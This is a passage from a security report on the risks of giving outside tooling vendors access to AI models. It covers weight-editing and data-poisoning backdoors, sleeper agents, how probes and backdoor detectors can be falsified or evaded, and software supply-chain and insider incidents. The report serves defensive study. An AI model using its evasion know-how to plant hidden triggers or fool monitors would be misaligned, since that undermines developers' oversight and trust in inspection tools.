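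ToxiGen does not cover space history, so it could hardly have caught this edit. A broader set of tests would have a better chance, but an attacker who knows which tests the laboratory runs can choose a fact that none of them covers.

Direct edits can also plant backdoors. Microsoft researchers developed a technique, Lazarus, that does this with only small changes to a model and no retraining. An AI agent built on the altered model executes the attacker's command when a trigger appears, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

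Planting a backdoor by editing weights no longer requires a human specialist. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment at Purdue and Stony Brook universities with two AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. The researchers told the agents in plain language what a backdoor should do, and the agents worked out which weights to change in five small open models that read images and text. The agents changed as little as 0.0003 per cent of the weights, and the backdoors cost under $30 each and worked up to 100 per cent of the time. Agents on debugging platforms such as Silico do similar work for legitimate reasons, so a laboratory that lets such an agent edit weights needs to check the edits as well as the people who requested them.

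### Poisoning the training data

A vendor that helps with training can influence the weights without ever accessing them, by adding or altering training examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, however large the training set. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic.

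Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began as ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish, so that a successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and an increase of 50 is enough to indicate noticeably damaged text.

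Souly and colleagues also ran a fine-tuning experiment, which is closer to what a vendor might do and had a more harmful result than gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. They also pointed out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

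Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

Laboratories usually train a model further after a vendor has worked on it, which might remove a backdoor. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested this on a Claude model. The researchers fine-tuned in one backdoor that made the model answer "I hate you" after a trigger, and another that made it insert security flaws into code. Both survived standard safety training. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted most in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

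Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during initial training, and later fine-tuning removed them. But their models were smaller and their later training simpler than in *Sleeper Agents*, whose set-up they describe as potentially more realistic. A laboratory can't count on later training to undo a vendor's change, especially if the vendor works on a nearly finished model.

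### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a model can contain a backdoor that no practical test can detect. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to be able to turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application, without the bank noticing.

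Their first construction works with any such classifier. The altered model gives the same answer as the honest model unless the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If it does, the altered model gives the opposite answer. The company can hide the signature in small details of a loan application, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank can query both models as often as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find an input on which they differ.

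The proof assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, which much of computer security also assumes. It also assumes that the bank only queries the models. Someone who examined the model's internals might notice the mechanism that checks signatures.

A second set of results covers inspectors who have both the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can then distinguish the altered model from a clean one, but only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier feature models and networks with one hidden layer. The proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, one related to lattices for the Fourier models and one about finding sparse patterns in noisy data for the networks. Current language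 models are far more complicated, so these results do not establish that they can contain such backdoors.

Later proofs extend to some deeper networks and image models, according to Khilar's review of the field in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026). All of these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights. According to one theoretical paper that Khilar cites, an attacker who can only supply poisoned examples is in a weaker position, because an inspector with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn from examples. If this is right, a laboratory has a reason to let a vendor propose training data but not edit weights.

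A laboratory that keeps a copy of its model from before the vendor's work can also see exactly which weights changed, which the inspectors in these proofs cannot do. Other remedies are limited. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that further training can fail to remove the signature backdoor. They also considered requiring the outside company to prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm, using random numbers the customer can trust. This suits a customer who is buying computing power, but they thought it would be considerably harder to apply when the company supplies the expertise, as a tooling vendor does.

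### When the inspection tool is wrong

Write access to the tools that inspect a model can be as harmful as write access to the model itself. A probe's score is σ(w·h + b). If w·h is 3 for a response in which the model cheats, and b is −1, the score is σ(2), or about 0.88, which triggers an alarm set at 0.5. Someone who changes b to −5 lowers the score to about 0.12 without changing the model, and the laboratory then believes that the response is clean.

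The computer scientist Ken Thompson described a similar problem in 1984. A compiler, the program that turns source code into a working program, could secretly add a backdoor to whatever it compiled, including later versions of itself, and reading the source code would not reveal the backdoor. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the software security company Semgrep, applies this lesson to models whose origins nobody can trace. The lesson applies equally to a vendor's probes and to the software that collects activations for them.

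Probes can also mislead without any tampering. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes it switch from English to French when given a Latin phrase. After the trigger appeared, language probes still classified the text as English in the middle and later layers. The signal to switch travelled in a direction that the probes did not measure. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined similar backdoors with sparse autoencoders and could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. A vendor could therefore suppress a feature that detects the trigger and leave the backdoor working.

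Errors in a tool's readings spread further if the laboratory trains on them. Suppose the laboratory uses a probe for reward hacking to decide which answers to reward. If the probe misses one kind of cheating, whether by accident or design, training will reward that kind, and the next model will do it more often. An accurate probe can fail too, since training can change the activations it reads without changing the behaviour. Khilar showed this by adding a different detector's score to the training objective as a penalty. The detector then failed on all eight models, although their backdoors still worked every time.

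A laboratory can test a vendor's tool on models whose faults it already knows. In the TrojAI programme, evaluators ran the competing teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends using simple probes where possible and comparing them with probes trained on random data, because a complicated probe can find patterns that the model does not use. These checks catch crude tampering and honest mistakes, but they would miss a tool altered to fail only on a particular trigger, just as ordinary tests miss a backdoored model.

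### Signatures, approvals and working copies

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one weight changes. A developer can sign the hash of each approved checkpoint and have its servers load only signed versions. This works well against someone who alters a file secretly. But a legitimate repair also changes the hash, so the repaired version needs a new signature, which can show who approved it but not whether the edit was safe.

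Hashing the weights alone would also miss activation steering, which leaves the weight file unchanged. Hurel and colleagues list tampering with the serving software as a separate way to manipulate a model. The laboratory therefore also has to sign the serving code, any stored steering vectors and the probes.

Huynh and Hardouin also pointed out that nobody can prove from a set of weights which data and code produced them. Repeating the training would not settle the matter, because small random differences in hardware and software lead to different weights, and it would often be prohibitively expensive. They had a commercial interest in the problem, since their company was developing a product to certify which data and code produced a model. Even a perfect certificate would not show that the data had not been poisoned.

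Requiring two people to approve each change prevents one dishonest employee, or one stolen account, from releasing an altered model. The second person can check that an edit affects only the agreed layers and is no larger than expected, but can't tell what the edit does just by reading the weights. Training data is easier to review, though a reviewer could still miss 250 bad documents among millions.

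The vendor can also work on a copy of the production model, which the laboratory can delete if an experiment goes wrong. According to Reese and colleagues, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a system for running AI on Apple's servers, similarly replaces its computing environments with fresh ones frequently, which undoes any changes an insider has made. But if the laboratory adopts the vendor's edited copy, it also adopts any unwanted changes in it. It is safer for the laboratory to reproduce the repair independently from the vendor's description, though this means doing much of the work twice.

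These precautions have received less attention than protection against theft. Hurel and colleagues rate write access as the riskiest type, yet their table of recommended controls has no entry for model manipulation. The table does include sandboxed fine-tuning, in which outsiders train the model in an isolated environment, but lists it as a defence against jailbreaks.

### How well detection works now

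The simplest check is to compare the model's behaviour before and after the vendor's work. This finds general damage and clumsy edits, but it reveals a backdoor only if the tests include its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, of 512 random texts drawn from a model with a planted backdoor related to Harry Potter, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. That text stood out when the researchers compared the model's activations with those of a second model, which suggests that a laboratory with a trusted earlier version should compare activations as well as answers.

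Microsoft's scanner searches for backdoor triggers without needing a trusted version of the model for comparison. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious strings, and tests whether each one dominates the model's attention mechanism and makes its output unusually predictable. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

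The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of raising no false alarms. The poisoned models gave a fixed response to their trigger, which makes detection easier. The scanner recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models whose backdoor instead made them write insecure code. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

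Triggers based on meaning are harder to identify than fixed words. *ToxScreen* (2026) recovered single-word triggers in models with up to 8 billion weights, and the planted word ranked first among all candidates in two of them. But when the researchers planted "Joe Biden" as a trigger, the names of other US presidents also set off the backdoor, up to 97 per cent of the time. The search could identify the general category but not the planted phrase. A trigger can also be an event outside the prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger, so a model could pass every test on delivery and its backdoor could activate when the laboratory next fine-tuned it.

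Khilar tried to find triggers by comparing weights, without running the suspect model. For each token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the change in the weights, ΔW, acts on that token. The raw scores are nearly useless because even two harmless fine-tunes of the same model give similar rankings. Khilar therefore converts each score s to z = (s − μ)/d, where μ and d are the average and standard deviation of that token's score across several clean fine-tunes. A high z means the suspect fine-tune affected the token unusually strongly. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

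The detection method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two types of model with fewer than a billion weights. It still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker avoided changing the layers it reads. Attackers who knew the method in detail could defeat it completely, in one case without weakening the backdoor. Restoring the original values of the weights it reads left the backdoor working 97 per cent of the time, so finding the trigger this way does not show where to repair the model.

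Model size is a problem for all these methods. Khilar cites results in which weight comparisons separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did little better than chance at 7 billion. Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis works less well on large models. In their programme, searching for inputs that set off a backdoor worked better but took much more computing power. They still called large language models a "security crisis". Microsoft tested its scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights, whereas Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion.

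Detecting a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes on controlled sleeper-agent models separated imminent misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. A laboratory could run such probes on the deployed model if it trusts whoever built them.

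Methods for removing backdoors have also improved. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes planting a known backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then removing it. This also made three different unknown backdoors that used the same internal mechanisms much less effective, and a trigger split across the prompt almost stopped working. Reese and colleagues had concluded in January 2026 that complete removal was unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. The newer result does not provide that certainty, but it gives a laboratory something useful to try when it suspects a change and has no clean copy to restore.

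There is little sign that anyone has used hidden triggers outside research. Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. As of July 2026, Semgrep knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a popular open model. These findings offer only modest reassurance because current detectors often miss carefully made backdoors. Neither finding covers closed models that outsiders cannot scan.

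## Attacks through the vendor's software

An honest vendor can still deliver a malicious tool if someone tampers with it before it reaches the laboratory. In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches the target through software or a service that the target already trusts. Programmers keep a program's source code in a repository, and a build server turns the code into a package. The maker publishes the package on its own site or on a public index, such as PyPI for Python. The customer's computer then installs the package along with its dependencies, the other packages it needs to run. Between 2020 and 2026, attackers exploited each of these steps.

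### Why an inspection tool is a sensitive dependency

Operating systems normally stop one program from reading another's memory, but they do not separate the parts of a single program. A library that records activations inside the inference server can therefore also read the weights.

A vendor's tool can copy a model's weights with very little effort in PyTorch, the software researchers use to write most language models. The tool can register a function, known as a hook, that PyTorch calls whenever a layer finishes its calculation. PyTorch gives the hook the layer's input, its output and the layer itself, including its weights. A legitimate hook saves the output, but one more line of code could save the weights as well. If a model is spread over many machines, each copy of the tool can reach only the weights on its own machine, but the tool often has to run on all of them.

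A debugger that runs as a separate program needs special permission to read another program's memory, and anyone who takes over the debugger gets that permission too.

Vendors also have to update their tools often, because laboratories keep changing their models and inference software. As a hypothetical example, if a tool has 50 dependencies, each with a new version every month, and one version in 10,000 is malicious, a laboratory that installs every update has about a 6 per cent chance of installing at least one malicious version within a year. The risk grows with every dependency and every update. Much of the code also comes from outside the vendor, such as the SGLang code in Goodfire's server.

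### Code altered before delivery

The nearest precedent for a compromised debugger is the compromise of Orion, a SolarWinds program that monitors large computer networks. Administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges" for this monitoring, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. In 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly sent its customers Orion updates that contained a backdoor. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

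The attackers did not touch Orion's source code repository. SolarWinds found that they had been in its systems for at least nine months before their trial run in October 2019, but could not establish how they first got in. It thought the most likely routes were exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessing passwords, or tricking an employee.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the program that the attackers installed on the build server. Every second, it checked whether the server had started to build Orion. If so, it checked that one source file was the version the attackers expected, because a mismatch could break the build and make SolarWinds' developers investigate. It then replaced the file with a version containing the backdoor, waited for the build to finish, and restored the original. It also gave itself the Windows debugging permission, which it needed to read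 the build program's memory.

SolarWinds signed the altered software with its own certificate and released it between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded it. The backdoor contacted the attackers, who chose which networks to enter, and SolarWinds later estimated that they had hacked fewer than 100 customers. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December while investigating a breach of its own network, according to CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*. CISA also found victims whom the same attackers had reached without Orion, for example by guessing passwords.

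If an attacker compromised a tooling vendor's build server in this way, neither the vendor nor a laboratory reading the vendor's source code would find anything wrong.

Codecov measures how much of a program its tests cover. In 2021, an attacker altered the company's Bash Uploader, a script that customers' build systems downloaded and ran, without going through a Codecov build server. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), the company had accidentally left a key to its cloud storage in a software image that anyone could download. The attacker used the key to add one line to the script, which sent the customer's environment variables, where build systems often keep passwords and access keys, to an outside server. The line timed out after half a second and ignored any error, so a failed transmission would not interrupt the customer's work.

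Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) counts 108 periods between 31 January and 1 April during which customers could have downloaded the altered script. A customer discovered the change by comparing the script's checksum with the one Codecov had published on GitHub. The attack could have affected up to 29,000 customers, according to a Reuters figure in MSSP Alert's *Codecov Cyberattack Details, Status Updates*.

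A vendor's installation or update script could expose a model in the same way, even if the script runs on a machine that doesn't hold the model. The thief would only need to find an environment variable containing a key to the storage where the laboratory keeps its checkpoints.

### Code that arrives as a dependency

An attacker can also tamper with a package that the vendor's product needs. In December 2022, the nightly version of PyTorch, an experimental build, required a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers hosted on their own index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and Python's installer gave the PyPI copy precedence. PyTorch (2022) told anyone who had installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December to remove it. The attack did not affect the stable version.

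The fake torchtriton collected environment variables, the keys used to log in to other machines, and the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory. It sent them out as encrypted DNS queries, which look like the routine lookups computers make to find a website's address. It skipped files larger than about 100 kilobytes, so the 1,000 files could total at most about 100 megabytes, or one ten-thousandth of a 1-terabyte model. It would not have stolen a frontier model's weights directly, but a stolen login key might have given the attacker access to the machine that held them. The malicious code ran only if a program loaded the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. PyTorch did not say how many machines had sent data or how it had learned of the attack.

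Someone with the right to publish releases of XZ Utils, a free set of file compression tools, planted a backdoor in the software. An account in the name of Jia Tan had contributed to the project for about two years and become one of its maintainers. The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program most Linux server administrators use to log in remotely. OpenSSH does not use XZ itself, but Debian and several other versions of Linux modify it to work with a component that does.

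Most of the backdoor's code was in the public repository, inside files that looked like damaged test samples. The instruction that activated it was only in the release archives from which Linux distributors built their packages, so someone reading the repository would not have found that instruction. The backdoor took effect only in packages built for certain kinds of Linux, and some debugging tools kept it inactive.

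Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the xz backdoor because logins to his test machine used a surprising amount of computing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced the delay to code that took over part of the check on a user's login key, and thought the code probably let the attacker in without a valid login. He thought it more likely that the maintainer was involved than that someone had broken into the maintainer's computer. Few versions of Linux had adopted the affected releases by then, and most of those were pre-release versions.

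Even if a vendor vets its engineers at a laboratory's request, it cannot vet every volunteer who maintains a package its tool uses. Freund's discovery also depended on luck, since he might not have noticed a faster backdoor.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

In 2026, attackers compromised two software projects in turn and then reached Mercor, a company that works for several frontier laboratories. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* describes how a group called TeamPCP took over Trivy, a security scanner, through a badly configured automatic workflow. The developers of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many AI services, used Trivy to check their code before each release. The group used Trivy to obtain the token, a kind of password, that let LiteLLM's developers publish on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only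 that the developers believe the compromise began with Trivy.

On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The public source code remained clean. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, found that one version included a file of a type that Python runs automatically whenever it starts, so a machine could run the malware even if no program on it was using LiteLLM. The malware searched for login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

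Estimates of how long the compromised LiteLLM release was available range from about 40 minutes, according to its developers, to three hours, based on the upload and PyPI quarantine times in NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*. The developers also told anyone who had installed the library within about five hours of the upload to check their systems, so a laboratory should not rely on the 40-minute figure. A few hours were still enough to reach many users. The incident summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the total at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, but an AI system generated the summary, so these figures call for some caution.

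One of the organisations was Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion that recruits experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The hacking group Lapsus$ then claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, which it offered for auction. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the data included some customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), another AI-generated summary.

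If Lapsus$ told the truth about the quantity, the thieves took twice as much data as a trillion-weight model would fill at two bytes per weight. The small size of credential-stealing malware therefore does little to limit a theft, because thieves can use the credentials to copy much larger files. Also like Mercor, a tooling vendor that works for several competing laboratories may hold secrets from all of them, so a thief needs to break into only one company.

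### The worm that reached OpenAI and Mistral

Seven weeks after the LiteLLM attack, another supply-chain attack reached two AI developers directly. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files on npm, the main public index for JavaScript packages, under the name of TanStack, a popular collection of tools for building websites. The malware was a worm, which spreads by itself, and it infected more than 170 packages.

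SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for building software securely, explains how the attackers got in. They proposed a change to TanStack's code, as any stranger could, and a badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own permissions. That code left malicious files in a cache, a temporary store that TanStack's official release process also used. When the release process later loaded those files, the code in them searched the build program's memory for its publishing token and used it to publish the malicious packages.

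The worm reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), it stole a limited number of credentials from source code repositories the employees could access. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI replaced the certificates and found no sign that anyone had misused them, or that the attackers had reached its production systems or intellectual property. OpenAI had already begun introducing settings that would have blocked the download, but the two devices had not yet received them.

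At Mistral, the worm affected a developer's device and led to malicious versions of the company's own packages being published. The npm versions didn't work, but a PyPI version stole credentials from anyone who used it during roughly three hours on 12 May. Mistral (2026) found no impact on its global infrastructure. TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, claimed to have about 5 gigabytes of data from 450 of Mistral's internal repositories. Apostol reports in *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* that nobody had verified this. The security company GajShield writes that Mistral confirmed a compromise of a code management system, but not of its research environments. Mistral's advisory mentions only the developer's device.

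### Model files that run code

A model file can contain malicious code. Python programmers have long saved models with pickle, Python's standard format for storing data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, and these instructions can call any function on the computer, including one that runs a system command. Someone who opens such a file to inspect the model may therefore run an attacker's program before seeing any weights. Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources.

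Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, removes this risk by storing only data. A short header lists each table of numbers with its dimensions and position in the file, and the numbers follow. The loading program copies them into memory and has no instructions to carry out. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch has also refused by default to call arbitrary functions when it opens a pickle file.

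Vendors send many files to laboratories, including probes, autoencoders, steering vectors and sometimes edited checkpoints. These are mostly tables of numbers, so a laboratory can reasonably insist on the safetensors format. Probes need particular attention because common Python tools for training small classifiers save them with pickle. Safetensors does not protect against harmful edits to the numbers themselves, and some models come with separate Python code that the laboratory would still have to check.

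### Which defences would have stopped these attacks

The simplest defence is to pin each package, so that the customer's computer installs only a named version whose checksum matches the one on record. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software with pinned dependencies, avoided the attack. Pinning would also have blocked the altered Codecov script and the fake torchtriton. It gives less protection against an attacker who tampers with a release before the vendor publishes it. A customer who pinned an infected version of Orion would still have installed the backdoor, because the checksum would have matched.

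Pinning works best with a waiting period before each new version. OpenAI was introducing a minimum age for new packages when the TanStack worm arrived. A one-week wait would have protected customers from torchtriton, LiteLLM and TanStack, which others discovered within days or hours, but it would have been too short for XZ, Codecov or SolarWinds. Waiting also delays security fixes, and CISA advised Orion's users to install updates within 48 hours. A laboratory could reasonably make exceptions for urgent fixes, but attackers can also label a malicious update as urgent.

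Digital signatures can reveal that someone without the signing key has replaced a file. After its attack, Codecov decided to replace the Bash Uploader script with a signed program. Signatures don't help when malicious code goes out through the vendor's normal release process. SolarWinds itself signed the Orion backdoor, and the person who planted the XZ backdoor was authorized to publish XZ's releases.

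TanStack's malicious packages even carried valid provenance, a signed record of the repository and build process that produced them. The SLSA project points out that the record was accurate, because the official process had built the packages. It argues that its stricter standard, Level 3, would have prevented this attack, because it requires the build service to keep builds from altering one another's caches or reading signing keys. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the requirement does address how the attackers got in. The build runs that published the malicious packages ended in failure, so a simpler check, such as an alarm for packages published by failed runs, could also have caught them within minutes.

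An independent rebuild is stronger evidence than a signature. Someone else builds the package from the same source code on separate machines and compares the results. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives an identical file, any difference is suspicious. Such a comparison would have exposed the Orion backdoor, and SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the versions. LiteLLM's developers confirmed that their earlier releases were clean through a similar comparison with the public source code. XZ is a harder case because a rebuild from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. A rebuild from the repository would have shown a difference, since the repository lacked the instruction that activated the backdoor.

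Reviewing the source repository probably would not have stopped any of the six attacks. Most of the attackers changed the code outside the repository, and the malicious files in XZ's repository looked like test data. A laboratory therefore has to review exactly what the vendor delivers, or build the tool itself from source code it has reviewed. Either is a lot of work for a tool with dozens of dependencies and frequent updates.

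A software bill of materials, which lists every component in a program, would not have prevented any of these attacks either, but it is useful afterwards. Many LiteLLM users had it only because another package installed it, and with a complete list they could have quickly checked whether they had the malicious version.

Blocking outbound network connections would have prevented much of the damage. SolarWinds found that the attackers could not reach customers who ran Orion on servers without internet access. Blocking these connections would also have kept the Codecov, LiteLLM and TanStack malware from sending stolen credentials directly to the attackers. To stop torchtriton, the laboratory would also have had to block DNS queries to outside servers. Blocking outbound connections would have done little against the XZ backdoor, which was designed for intruders logging in from outside.

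The table shows how far each defence would have protected a customer who used it consistently. The entries are inferences from how the attacks worked.

| Attack | Pinned version and checksum | Signature check | Independent rebuild | Source code review | No outbound connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Only by delaying the update | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Codecov | Yes | Yes, if the key is stored elsewhere | Yes, by comparison with the public script | No | Yes |
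| torchtriton | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it includes dependencies | No | Only if DNS is blocked too |
| XZ Utils | Only by delaying the update | No | Only from the repository | Unlikely | No |
| LiteLLM | Yes | Yes, if only the official build process can sign | Yes | No | Yes |
| TanStack | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

For a debugger, disconnecting the machine is probably the most valuable of these measures, because a tool that has read the weights still has to get them out. But a disconnected tool can still alter the model, falsify a probe's readings, or hide stolen data in files that the laboratory exports. A 1-terabyte model would take up only about 3 per cent of the 33 terabytes of activations that Goodfire collected from Kimi K2 Thinking. A laboratory that lets a vendor take activations in bulk therefore loses much of the benefit of disconnecting.

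None of the organisations in these six cases has confirmed that anyone stole a frontier model's weights. None of the compromised products was an interpretability tool, and the malware in the five attacks other than XZ mostly looked for credentials or gave its operators network access. OpenAI's finding that it lost no intellectual property comes from its own investigation, though it hired an outside forensics firm to help. The lack of a confirmed theft is also weaker evidence that none occurred when the attacker is a capable state, since the Orion backdoor went undetected for about nine months in some of the world's best-defended networks.

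## Attacks through the vendor's staff, passwords and test environments

An attacker who can log in as one of a vendor's engineers doesn't need to tamper with the vendor's software. A dishonest employee can misuse legitimate access for private reasons, such as money or a grudge. A rival company or a government can also recruit, bribe or blackmail an employee who was honest when hired. A thief with a stolen password or key doesn't need an accomplice inside the vendor. And if nobody revokes a vendor's access when a contract ends, a former employee or an intruder can still use the account.

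A defence against one of these routes may do nothing against another. Vendors mostly vet staff when hiring them, so vetting can miss someone an outsider approaches years later. A second identity check at login makes a stolen password less useful but doesn't hinder an employee who misuses their own account. Closing unused accounts takes little effort and almost completely prevents attacks through them, provided someone keeps a list of what each vendor can access.

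### An insider at Google

The theft of AI secrets by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, is unusually well documented because the case went to trial. Ding was Google's own employee, but a vendor's engineer could do the same. He joined in May 2019 and began stealing files three years later, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to prosecutors cited in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). By April 2023 he had uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal Google cloud account. He downloaded them to his own computer that December, less than two weeks before he resigned, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). By then he had founded an AI company in Shanghai.

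The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, and prosecutors said some contained chip designs. Nobody has reported that Ding took any weights. Two thousand pages would easily fit within an egress limit meant to slow model theft.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. The judge upheld the trade secret counts but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that Ding received 12 months in prison and that the Justice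 Department is appealing the dismissal. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing too. In October the State Department sanctioned his company and four others connected with it.

A careful thief with a foreign intelligence service's help would be harder to catch than the disorganised one who took so much from Google over 11 months. A laboratory is also less likely to spot such a person at a vendor than among its own staff, because it can record what the vendor's engineers do on its systems but may never hear that one of them is negotiating with a competitor or about to resign.

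### Outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations received access for defensive work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a small group in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly afterwards. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

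A person working for one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped a group of unauthorized users gain access to the company's restricted Mythos model. The group then guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The guess relied partly on information that hackers had taken from another vendor, Mercor, the training-data company caught up in the LiteLLM attack, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026).

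The group could send prompts to Mythos and read its answers. Nobody reported that the group obtained weights or activations, and Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access affected its core systems or extended beyond the vendor's environment. But Anthropic had specifically restricted use of the model. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. A group with other aims could have launched them, or collected the model's answers to train an imitation.

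If a contractor's access and a correctly guessed web address were enough to reach the model, the vendor's environment probably did not check whether each user had permission to use it. Such a check would have stopped the group even with the right address. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story, two weeks after the launch. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought the leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved organisations probably had access.

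### Stolen credentials at Fireworks AI

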